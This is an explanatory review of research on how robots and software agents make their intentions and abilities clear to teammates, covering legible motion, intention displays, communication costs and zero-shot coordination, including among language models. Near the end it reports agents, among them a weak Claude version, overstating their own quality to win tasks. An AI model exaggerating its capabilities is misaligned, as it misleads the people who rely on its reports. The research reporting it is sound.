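Partners use context as well as movement to predict what a teammate will do. *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions* (2026) found that when a leader and a follower moved objects in a cooperative task, leaders looked at the object the follower would take before the follower touched it. The leaders relied on the movement of the follower's hand, but could sometimes guess earlier because there were only a few objects the follower could take.

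### Watching a robot reach

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions of legibility and predictability on 432 people recruited online. Each participant watched slowed-down videos of a dot, the robot HERB or a person reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Each character had a fairly direct path, which scored higher on the formula for predictability, and a path that swung away from the wrong object, which scored higher on the formula for legibility.

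Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was significant, but path type explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. A large effect would have been surprising for HERB at least, because its two paths differed by only 0.04 in computed legibility. The legible path's advantage was weakest for the human reach. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

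Other participants imagined and drew the path they expected before rating how well each video matched it. For the dot and the human, the direct path matched better than the legible one. (The printed significance level for the human, p = 0.28, wouldn't support this and is presumably a misprint for 0.028.) For HERB, the legible path matched at least as well as the direct one. Some people had drawn straight lines for HERB, and others something much like the exaggerated, legible path.

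The five people the researchers then interviewed about HERB gave reasons that had a lot to do with its body. One thought the hand was so big it would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time because it wasn't flexible enough to reach straight for the target, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A designer who wants a robot to move predictably therefore has to know what people believe it can do.

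In a further experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much exaggeration helps. They showed each of 320 people one of seven paths for the dot, from the most efficient to one with a very loose limit on inefficiency. This limit, β, is the edge of the trust region. Scores rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. The researchers were surprised that scores did not fall significantly even when β was 320.

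On the most exaggerated path, most people guessed at the first big swing, and the rest tended to wait until the dot had nearly arrived, so the score barely reflected how clear the middle of the movement was. In a follow-up, 90 people watched half of a path before guessing. They were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than on either the most efficient path or the most exaggerated one. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither object. A teammate who looks up halfway through such a movement may therefore not understand it, even if it would have been clear to them from the start.

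### When a straight path is clearer

Some experiments have found that exaggeration doesn't help or even makes things worse. Kebüde and colleagues filmed people, then gave a simulated robot arm the same cues and showed 30 people 96 short videos of it reaching for one of two objects. Viewers stopped each video when they were sure of the target. The table shows the average share of the video that had played by then, with a wrong guess counted as 1. Lower numbers are better.

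| Cues in the robot's movement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Changed grip | 0.52 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.49 |
| Slower movement and changed grip | 0.46 |
| All four cues (the fourth was opening the hand earlier) | 0.44 |

Exaggeration alone made viewers slower or less accurate. Combined with a change of grip, it seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benefit of slower movement may be partly an artefact, because a half-second reaction time takes up a smaller share of a longer video.

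The viewers watched on a flat screen from the far side of the table, where depth was hard to judge, and the arm always exaggerated its motion sideways. Its path came from one of the people in the first experiment, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa computed theirs to separate the two goals. The result is therefore evidence against adding a swerve without checking how it looks to the viewer, but weaker evidence against legible motion in general.

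In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues compared motions of a Baxter robot towards one of many targets in front of it. Kebüde and colleagues report that straight motions conveyed the target better than curved ones in this study. This result may not conflict with the legibility formula, because the formula can favour a straight path when a target has neighbours on both sides.

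*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several of these designs. According to Kebüde and colleagues, none was consistently best, and simpler motions could be as clear as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was. A robot probably shouldn't exaggerate by default with a new partner. Exaggeration makes most sense when two likely goals are close together and the partner can see the movement that distinguishes them.

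### Making tea with a robot

A teammate has to act on a goal as well as recognise it, so recognising one in a video is only a first step. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect ingredients from the bins of that colour.

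Each person worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order. One moved predictably and one legibly. In the third, "functional" version, a standard planner tried random arm positions until it found a path without collisions. Such planners give a different path each time, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set, so this version shows a bad result of ordinary planning rather than a typical one.

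Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so people had to guess on the first and third orders and knew the answer on the second and fourth. The front cups stood well apart, but the back cups were closer together and further from the robot, which made the third order the ambiguous one.

On that order, people recognised the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. This held for 17 of the 18 participants, which is strong evidence even from a small group. Functional motion was much slower than either. On the first order, legible motion had no advantage, because an efficient reach towards a well-separated cup is already clear enough.

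Most of the time saved was lost by the end of the task. The researchers timed each order until the last ingredient touched the tray, and the average difference between legible and predictable motion was no longer significant (p = .27). In videos, some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, so they took longer to gather the ingredients. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished their part sooner with legible motion. A sign test, which considers only whether each person was faster, would give p ≈ .008, so legible motion may well have saved a little time.

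Even a larger gain would not necessarily have produced the tea any sooner, because the robot generally took longer over its part than the person did. The order is complete at whichever of these times is later:

the robot's time, or the person's recognition time + gathering time

Suppose the robot needs 15 seconds and the person needs 6 to gather the ingredients. If legible motion cuts the time the person takes to recognize the robot's intention from 6 seconds to 4, the person finishes after 10 seconds instead of 12, but the order still takes 15. Clearer intentions shorten a joint task only if the partner who has to recognize them would otherwise finish last.

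Twelve of the 18 participants chose the legible version overall, although ratings of trust, comfort and fluency were not significantly higher for it than for the predictable one. The functional robot's random movement looked deliberately deceptive to several of them. One said that it had "tricked me", and another thought it was "playing on purpose".

The participants also came to believe that they had expected the legible motion. They tended to rate it as more predictable than the efficient path, even though the practice round had used predictable motion. Some described the efficient path as inefficient, or wrongly said that it headed for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. People seem to have taken whichever movement was easiest to work with as the natural one.

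To check, they showed videos online to 16 people who were not making tea. The viewers first imagined how the robot would reach for the cup, then chose the predictable path as the better match about 70 per cent of the time. The follow-up was small, but it suggests that asking teammates whether a robot moved as expected is a poor way to measure predictability, at least after a task where they had to guess its goal.

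The task was scripted so that only the robot's motion varied. The robot never reacted to the person, it fetched the cups in the same order in all three test rounds, and people knew they were supposed to guess. One participant spotted the repeated order and hardly needed to watch. The scripting makes it easier to attribute the 33 per cent to the motion, but teammates in ordinary work have other things to look at and may not be watching the arm.

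### Clearer intentions can make a robot look more capable

Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a person and a robot convey information to each other. In the task, the person picked up one of two cups and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to use the same bin. The robot approached the bin either predictably or legibly. It also recognised the person's choice of cup either early, from the movement of the hand, or only after the person had taken the cup.

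Eighteen students tried all four combinations. Legible motion had only a marginal effect on how soon they first moved towards a bin (p < .09) and no significant effect on how long they took from there to pouring. A sample this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, because a standard test comparing 18 people with themselves has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

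The students' ratings changed more clearly. They thought the team was more fluent with legible motion and that the robot contributed more. They also rated the robot as more capable, on a scale that covered its intelligence and their confidence in its ability to help. The robot had the same arm and did the same pouring in both versions, so a robot that makes its intention clear can seem more capable without demonstrating any more ability. This is harmless when the robot can do the job, but a partner might rely on it too much when it can't.

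### Signals at the right time and in view

Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives more weight to the early part of a movement, but a partner may not need information early. *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) studies a robot that walks with a person to a destination only the robot knows. If there are several entrances along a corridor, it is best to walk straight on at first, whichever entrance they are going to. The person only needs to know more just before the first entrance, where someone who is unsure will slow down or stop.

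Their planner tracks what the person probably believes and uses this to predict what they will do. It counts the hesitation at the entrance as a loss to the team, and the robot signals only when doing so prevents more loss than it causes. Near the entrance, a slight turn is enough to show that the robot is going past, but showing this earlier would take a larger and odder movement.

People who walked with both versions found this robot more natural and more fluent to work with than one using legible motion. They rated it as highly or higher on all 18 questions, including those about how clear its intentions were. Corridors suit the method because a delay does no harm before the first entrance. In the tea task, the person was waiting for the information from the start, so the planner should behave much like a legible one.

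The planner also needs a good model of the partner, including whether the person is unsure, what they need to find out and how they will act until they do. In the experiment, the robot had this information by design. With a stranger it might have to guess, and if it wrongly assumed its partner knew the way, it would stay silent at the entrance.

A signal also has to be where the partner can see it. The leaders in Vesper and Richardson's experiment stopped exaggerating when followers couldn't see the whole movement, but a robot that follows the basic formula would keep exaggerating. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni used where a customer is sitting and looking to design robot waiters' paths, so that the informative movements fall within the customer's field of view. They tested the idea online with 300 people, using videos of a restaurant filmed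 from the customer's seat.

### Adding lights, words and sound

Dragan and colleagues left open when a robot should show its intention through movement and when it should just speak. Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that includes both kinds of signal. People watch short videos of a four-legged robot and predict what it will do next. The robot may signal through expressive movement or through lights, text or sound. Some videos have no signal or only one, while others have two signals that agree or conflict.

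If two signals that agree work no better than one, the second is unnecessary. If they conflict, as when the robot leans left while its lights point right, people's predictions show which signal they trust more. This matters when a robot has a faulty light or an out-of-date message, because a partner who relies on the light or message will ignore the movement that would have corrected the error.

### An agent that displays its plans

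*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) tested explicit signals from a software agent in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks fetch onions and tomatoes, put them in a pot, and plate and serve the soup. They have to divide the work and avoid bumping into each other. Sixty people each played 50 games of 50 seconds with an agent that followed a simple planning algorithm.

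Half of the participants could see the agent's intentions on the screen, while the other half saw only the kitchen. The display covered three levels, from the agent's overall goal down to its immediate movement, and showed the recipe it was working on and the actions it would take.

| Measure | Difference when people saw the intentions | p |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | None detected | .370 |
| Key presses | Fewer | .046 |
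| Trust in the agent | Higher | .028 |
| Perceived contribution of the agent | Higher | .019 |
| Perceived fluency | Higher, but not quite significantly | .056 |

The display did not help teams serve more soup. People pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as filling the pot or serving a dish, so they may have wasted fewer moves. They also trusted the agent more and gave it more credit, although its share of the useful work rose less than they thought.

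Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that the display made the agent more acceptable, but they did not measure acceptance directly. They used the agent's perceived contribution as a proxy, reasoning that people who credit an agent with more of the work are more willing to leave work to it. Several of the p-values are also only just below .05. The increase in trust is more convincing because it appeared again in a second experiment.

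That experiment is one of three that Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari describe in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*. This time 68 people could also hand items to the agent. Those who saw the agent's intentions devoted a larger share of their actions to handing it items (p = .003). They also trusted it more, but their teams scored significantly worse.

The likely reason is that the agent performed poorly. In the first experiment, teams had tended to score higher when the person did more and the agent did less. People who handed an onion to the slow agent could have put it in the pot themselves. The display showed people what the agent was going to do, which made it easier to cooperate with, but not how well the agent would do it. People who knew less about its plans apparently did better because they left it alone.

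Berberian and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not vary the agent's skill. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a more efficient agent, or with tasks that force the two cooks to work together. If the explanation is right, the same display should raise the score under those conditions.

The third experiment, with 100 people, did include kitchens where only the person could reach some ingredients, so the agent couldn't finish a recipe alone. The reported results cover how people felt about the game, not how much soup they served. In these kitchens, people who saw the agent's intentions felt more responsible for the outcome. Their sense of control also reflected more accurately how a game was going. It was higher when the game went well and lower when the two cooks got in each other's way.

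## Simulated teams of planning and learning agents

The agent in the Overcooked experiments could use its display without penalty. Other signals have drawbacks. A radio message takes time, a question interrupts a colleague, and a route that makes the agent's intention clear may be longer than a direct one. In simulations, researchers can quantify these drawbacks and run the same team hundreds of times with and without the signal.

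### What teammates owe each other

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) builds on the theory of joint intentions developed by the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. They distinguish drivers in a convoy, who are a team, from drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by obeying the signs. A team is jointly committed to a goal if its members all know that they all want it and that they haven't achieved it yet. They must also stay committed until everyone knows that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who discovers one of these things privately can stop pursuing the goal, but must then make sure right away that the others find out.

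Tambe turned the theory into a program called STEAM after a series of failures among simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. The pilots had followed coordination rules written by hand for particular situations. In one exercise, the commander broke off a fight and flew home without telling its company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report.

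With STEAM, the leader proposes each team activity and nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. Whoever learns that the activity is over or can't succeed tells the rest. In test runs, this prevented almost all of the earlier failures. Tambe also reused all 283 of STEAM's rules, unchanged, for a second kind of helicopter mission. STEAM doesn't support negotiation, so the leader's choice stands even if a pilot disagrees.

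### When telling costs more than it saves

Joint intentions require teammates to end up knowing, which doesn't always take a message. If they have probably seen the same thing, an agent can save itself the trouble. A STEAM agent therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, C_mt is what the team loses if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message.

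Suppose A finds a crack in a side panel that makes the cabinet frame impossible to build. There is a 30 per cent chance that B hasn't noticed, in which case B will waste 10 minutes on the drawers. Explaining takes 1 minute. Staying silent wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, so A should speak up. If the panel split with a loud bang, the chance that B missed it might be only 5 per cent. Staying silent would then waste only half a minute on average, so A should say nothing.

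A may also be unsure whether the crack matters. If δ is the probability that it does, and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

With even odds that the crack matters and a false alarm that wastes 4 minutes, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 3, so A shouldn't announce that the frame is impossible. For such cases, STEAM has a milder message warning that the goal is under threat, which helps less but carries no penalty for a false alarm. A pilot that can't perform its role sends this kind of warning, and a teammate with the right skills can then take over. The designers have to tell the pilots in advance who can do what.

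Tambe compared teams that used the cost rule with "cautious" teams that always sent the message and "reckless" teams that hardly ever did. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as those using the rule, and with more than six or seven pilots their simulations could no longer run in real time. In the attack mission, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle because nobody sent a necessary message. In a transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, so the rule produced more than were needed. But when Tambe made some of the helicopters late, the reckless team went wrong and the team using the rule coped.

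STEAM's estimates were crude: it rated probabilities and costs only as low, medium or high, and the designers supplied the costs. It estimated τ by assuming that pilots in the same place could see the same things. That assumption is reasonable for identical pilots, but A doesn't know what a stranger can see, or whether the stranger accepts any duty to report.

### When a question is worth asking

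An agent that can't rely on its partner to volunteer information can ask for it. The value of a question is the difference between how well the agent expects to do with the answer and without it:

value = average result if the agent plans after hearing the answer − result of its best plan without the answer

Suppose A has to bring B a tool, and thinks B will need the screwdriver with probability 0.7 and the mallet with probability 0.3. The tools are at opposite ends of the workshop, and fetching the wrong one wastes 6 minutes. Without asking, A's best plan is to fetch the screwdriver, which wastes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 minutes on average. A truthful answer from B would save that time, so A should ask if the question takes only 1 minute. If A is 90 per cent sure which tool B will need, asking would save only 0.6 minutes on average, so A should fetch that tool without asking.

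An agent can be unsure of its teammate's plan and still gain nothing by asking. If both tools are in the same box, A can walk to the box first and lose nothing by waiting to find out. If B is about to reveal its plan anyway, A can watch instead of asking. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) use both ideas in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* to decide when an agent should question an unfamiliar teammate. Their agent considers a question only while the teammate's plan is ambiguous and the agent's own best move depends on the answer.

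The estimate of how long the ambiguity will last is the average number of steps until the teammate does something that fits only one of two goals. In one example, the teammate's goal is four squares east and one north, and the only other possible goal is to the south-east. There are five shortest routes to the true goal, and the northward step, which reveals the goal, is equally likely to come at any of the five positions. The average is therefore three steps. An agent that planned for the worst case of five might ask about the goal unnecessarily, just before the teammate's movement revealed it.

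Macke and colleagues tested the method on 100 random layouts of a workshop with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. A fetcher had to bring the right tool to a worker, and could ask whether the worker was heading to any of a chosen set of workstations. Each question carried a fixed penalty plus a further penalty for every workstation it named. With no penalty per workstation, the method did about as well as simpler rules of thumb, but it did much better than they did as that penalty rose. It also asked fewer questions when the penalties were high.

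The worker in these tests always told the truth and always took a shortest route. The fetcher relied on this and ruled out a goal after a single step that wasn't on a shortest route there. A worker that took a longer route to make its destination clear could therefore have convinced the fetcher that it was going somewhere else.

An unfamiliar teammate may not be able to answer questions about goals or joint plans. Sarratt and Jhala (2016), in *Policy Communication for Coordination with Unknown Teammates*, point out that it still has to choose an action in each situation, so a teammate can ask what it would do in a particular one. They tested this with two hunters chasing four prey through a maze. The questions clustered at junctions, where the teammate's choice was hardest to predict, and near the start, where the answer affected more of the plan.

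The questioning agent also learned from watching its teammate. In the short companion paper *Communicating Intentions for Coordination with Unknown Teammates*, Santarra and Jhala (2016) found that the agent asked fewer questions over repeated games with a teammate that always behaved the same way. With a teammate that kept switching targets and making random moves, the decline was not significant, although the longer paper reports a weak decline with a similar teammate. The main measure of benefit was the agent's own estimate of its prospects, not how soon the hunters caught anything. That estimate will be wrong if the agent has the wrong model of its teammate.

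### A leader that makes its targets clear

Faria and colleagues tested whether a team works faster when one member shows its intentions through its actions alone. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to visit a set of targets, and a follower had to infer each target by watching the leader. The leader was either ordinary, trying only to finish the task well, or legible, trained as a policy-legible MDP to make its targets clear.

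In the foraging task, the pair had to collect six food items scattered over a grid. Neither agent could pick up an item alone, so the follower had to work out where to go. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations with each leader on each of seven grid sizes, and discarded a few in which the software failed to register a pickup.

With the legible leader, followers identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones. The teams finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes. On the other two, they took 38 steps instead of 39 (5 × 5) and 54 instead of 55 (8 × 8).

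The next table shows how consistent the advantage was. It converts the published test statistics into the chance that a randomly chosen run with the legible leader beat a randomly chosen run with the ordinary one, where 50 per cent would mean no advantage.

| Grid | Follower identified items sooner | Team finished sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 57% | Not significant |
| 6 × 6 | 61% | 58% |
| 7 × 7 | 62% | 60% |
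| 8 × 8 | 72% | Not significant |
| 10 × 10 | 76% | 59% |
| 15 × 15 | 79% | 59% |
| 20 × 20 | 75% | 57% |

Faria and colleagues report that inference improved significantly at every grid size, but their p-value for the 5 × 5 grid is 0.08, which would not be significant. This may be a misprint, because their test statistic for 249 runs with each leader corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008.

The advantage in finishing the task was much less consistent than the advantage in inference, at least on the larger grids. Similarly, people who made tea with a real robot lost most of the time they had gained by recognising the cup early. In the foraging task, both agents must reach an item before they can collect it, so a leader that takes a longer route to make its target clear may arrive later and use up the time the follower saved.

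### When the targets run away

In the second task, a pursuit, two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order that only the leader knew. The prey moved to stay as far from both hunters as possible. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations with each leader on each of three grid sizes.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, ordinary leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did followers identify prey sooner with the legible leader? |
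|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | About 113 | About 90 | Yes |
| 15 × 15 | About 135 | About 135 | Yes |
| 20 × 20 | About 315 | About 315 | No |

Legible leaders improved the follower's inference most on the larger grids in the foraging task, but in the pursuit task they helped the team finish sooner only on the smallest grid. Faria and colleagues suggest that this is because legible movement takes longer. Food stays where it is while the leader takes a roundabout route, but prey can use the delay to escape or cluster together. An ordinary leader goes straight for its target, which gives the prey less opportunity to do either.

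The result on the 15 × 15 grid fits this explanation well, because followers understood the leader sooner but the team didn't catch the prey any faster. On the 20 × 20 grid, followers didn't understand the leader any sooner. Perhaps the prey moved so much during a long approach that the leader's path stopped pointing clearly to one of them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Opponents could also exploit a legible leader by reading its signals. If the prey worked out which of them the leader was after, that one could flee early while the others saved their effort. The prey in this study kept away from both hunters without trying to guess the target, so the results don't include any loss from revealing the plan. Legible behaviour might do worse against opponents that can infer intentions. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader could move legibly while the prey are spread out and switch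 to direct pursuit when they start to cluster.

### Learning to be clear

Liu and colleagues reported larger gains from their learning agents, which earn a bonus for actions that bring a teammate's belief closer to the truth. Their main test was the maze in which only the leader knows which of the four exits to use. Without the bonus, the follower guessed the exit correctly in fewer than 70 per cent of games and took nearly half the game to do so. As the bonus increased, the follower's accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent and the time it took almost halved.

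With a small bonus, the pair scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.54 for the best standard method. In a second task, three agents had to reach one of six landmarks, but the second agent could see only the first, and the third could see only the second. The best legible team scored −1.39, and the best standard method scored −1.88.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of legibility, because the legible agents also had a routine for inferring one another's goals, which the standard methods lacked. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in the maze by switching off only the bonus. The bonus raised the success rate from 15 to 20 per cent with one learning algorithm and by 10 per cent with another. They also designed both tasks to reward quick recognition of goals, and they say that the method's performance on other tasks is unknown.

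The followers in both studies were easier to signal to than a stranger would be. Faria and colleagues' follower used Bayes' rule to judge which target best explained the leader's actions, much as the leader's training assumed it would. Liu and colleagues' follower found out the true exit after each of about 250,000 games and used it to improve its guesses. A new partner might have only one game to learn from, and might expect quite different behaviour from the leader.

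The agents' roles were also fixed. The leader always had the information and the follower always tried to infer it, so they never had to settle who should lead. A and B do have to settle this when they both start on the frame.

### How training partners develop private codes

The agents that gave the mismatched Hanabi hints were clear to their training partners but confusing to everyone else. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes another private code, in which "blue" means "play your first card from the left".

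Suppose a pair of agents uses the game's five colours to indicate the five positions in a hand. There are 120 ways to match colours to positions, and all work equally well if both partners use the same one. Ordinary training rewards the pair for its score, so it reinforces whichever code the agents happen to find. A pair trained separately will probably end up with a different code. On average, two codes agree on only one colour in five, so an agent partnered with one from another pair would usually play the wrong card. Training doesn't reveal this problem, because each agent always plays with a partner that shares its code.

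Other-play, the name that Hu and colleagues gave to their label-shuffling method, makes such codes fail during training. It looks for the pair of policies with the highest value of

average over all relabellings φ of score(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies. In Hanabi, each φ is a different shuffle of the colours. A code that links colours to positions now works only about one time in five, and the agents do better with hints that mean the same thing whatever the colours are called.

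In the lever game, the same formula favours the 0.9-point lever because relabelling leaves it in place. Relabelling shuffles the nine higher-scoring levers, so partners who use them match only one time in nine.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that other-play helped, as did training some agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. This training encouraged the agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

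| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with an existing agent trained by ordinary self-play. The players scored 15.75 on average with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

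The self-play agent had scored about 21 with partners whose training differed from its own only in the random starting point. Such a score is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent will play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines a related weakness of this standard test by studying how well methods hold up when their implementation details change.

Other-play also leaves some private codes intact. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are swapped. The designer also has to specify which features are interchangeable, and finding them automatically is a hard computational problem. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues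 had tried something similar without success, but training all the agents at the same time produced competitive results, including with a program that imitates human players.

### Where work on unseen partners stands

Recent work has moved on to partners that an agent can't always see. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train an agent to infer where a hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. The agent learns from what both partners see during training, but afterwards it has only its own view. The method had the highest average score on all three benchmarks, and they also tested it with people. It improves the agent's ability to read its partner instead of making the partner's behavior clearer, which is useful when a partner moves clearly but out of sight.

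*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often have the problem of private codes even though they share human languages. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either of them can also end the game for a reward of a point or less.

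If both players know that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 points by using the light. But strangers have no reason to prefer that code to its opposite. If Bob has to guess the code, his answer is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5 points.

Many pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but decided that "on" most naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 thought it naturally meant "dog". Some models playing Alice switched the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

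Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves didn't help. When GPT-5.2 played Alice without being told this, it removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on. It acted as though its copy would understand, but it had no consistent code to share.

More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, while some much larger models didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

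Words can give agents common ground, though. In a simplified version of Hanabi, models that wrote their strategies as computer code coordinated almost perfectly by matching A to 1 and C to 2. Older methods that ignore the labels would have settled for a safer option with a lower reward. But alphabetical order can change in translation, so two agents that read the same game in different languages could reverse each other's code. For example, cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

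Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles and include it in their agents' prompts. In their version, an agent should avoid any signal or division of roles that it could swap for an equally good alternative. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They helped much less when models wrote a complete strategy as code before playing.

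The principles can also make agents too cautious. In games long enough for partners to establish a code as they played, the models kept choosing the safe option instead. Hayler and colleagues prefer this to the opposite mistake, in which each agent confidently follows a code that its partner doesn't share.

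## How an agent can make its capabilities known

As the Overcooked experiments suggested, a partner doesn't learn how well an agent will carry out its plans just by seeing them. To convey its ability, an agent can state what it can do, demonstrate it, or leave its partner to infer it from ordinary behaviour. A statement takes little effort but may be false, a demonstration takes more effort, and a partner can infer wrongly when the behaviour has several explanations.

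### What the information is worth

Suppose A is deciding whether to lift a heavy cabinet frame with B. If B can lift its end, the pair gains 10. If B can't, the frame falls and they lose 4. A could instead take the frame apart and carry the pieces alone, for a gain of 4 whether or not B can lift. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B can lift its end.

If A knows nothing more, the lift is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

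so A plays safe and the pair get 4. If A can find out reliably before choosing, it lifts with an able B and plays safe with an unable one, and the pair can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

The information is worth 3, so if B has to attempt the demonstration to find out whether it is able, the demonstration is worth making when it lowers the payoff by less than 3. If B already knows whether it is able, and A takes the absence of a demonstration to mean that B is unable, only an able B needs to make one. The demonstration is then worth making if it lowers the payoff by less than 6, the difference between the payoffs for lifting and playing safe.

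A should lift if it thinks the chance that B is able is more than 4/7 (about 57 per cent). Information about B's ability is most valuable at that threshold, where it is worth about 3.4. If A is already 90 per cent sure that B is able, the information is worth only 0.8, because A would lift anyway and would usually be right.

A statement can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Go back to even odds, and suppose that an able B always says "I can lift it", and an unable B also says so with probability f. Each false claim costs the pair 8, because they lose 4 instead of gaining 4. If A acts on what B says, the statement is worth

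3 − 4f

If half of unable agents claim to be able, the statement is still worth 1. If three-quarters do, it is worth nothing.

### When the agent wants the job

Now suppose B earns 2 whenever A chooses it for the lift, even if the frame falls. Even a B that can't lift the frame then gains by saying it can, so every B makes the claim and A learns nothing from it, just as the company learned nothing from Sally's claim of high ability.

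A demonstration can restore the information if it is harder for an unable agent. Suppose being chosen is worth 2 to B, and B could demonstrate its ability by holding one end of the frame off the floor for a minute. This takes an able B effort worth 1, while an unable B would have to hire a hoist for 3. An able B would gain 1 and an unable B would lose 1, so only an able B would do it. If the demonstration were equally hard for both kinds of agent, it wouldn't distinguish them, because both would make it at an effort of 1 and neither would at 3. The reward also matters, because if being chosen were worth 4, an unable B would gain by hiring the hoist.

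The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of signal in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his main example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers gain by getting it, so education identifies them even though it doesn't make them more productive. Raising the requirement within that range makes the signal more expensive without making it more informative.

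Without such a difference in cost, relying on claims can be worse than ignoring them. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality so much that they claimed the highest scores. Picking the agent with the highest claim always selected an exaggerator, and the exaggerators happened to be poor, so average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for picking at random and 0.95 for picking by true quality. Picking by claims did worse than picking at random in ten of 36 variations of the set-up, mainly those in which at least 30 per cent of the agents exaggerated by a lot.

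Prakash also tried this with three versions of Claude on ten reasoning tasks. The weakest, which could answer only in a sentence or two, claimed to be the best. Trusting the claims gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for random choice. But always picking the strongest model also gave 9.3, so this small test is weak evidence that knowing true quality helps. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of risks in company workflows, lists the gaming of capability signals as a risk when agents bid for work.

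Another remedy is to pay B only if the lift succeeds and fine it if the frame falls. An agent that knows it can't lift the frame then has no reason to volunteer. This makes agents more honest about their abilities, but it doesn't help if B is mistaken about its own.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

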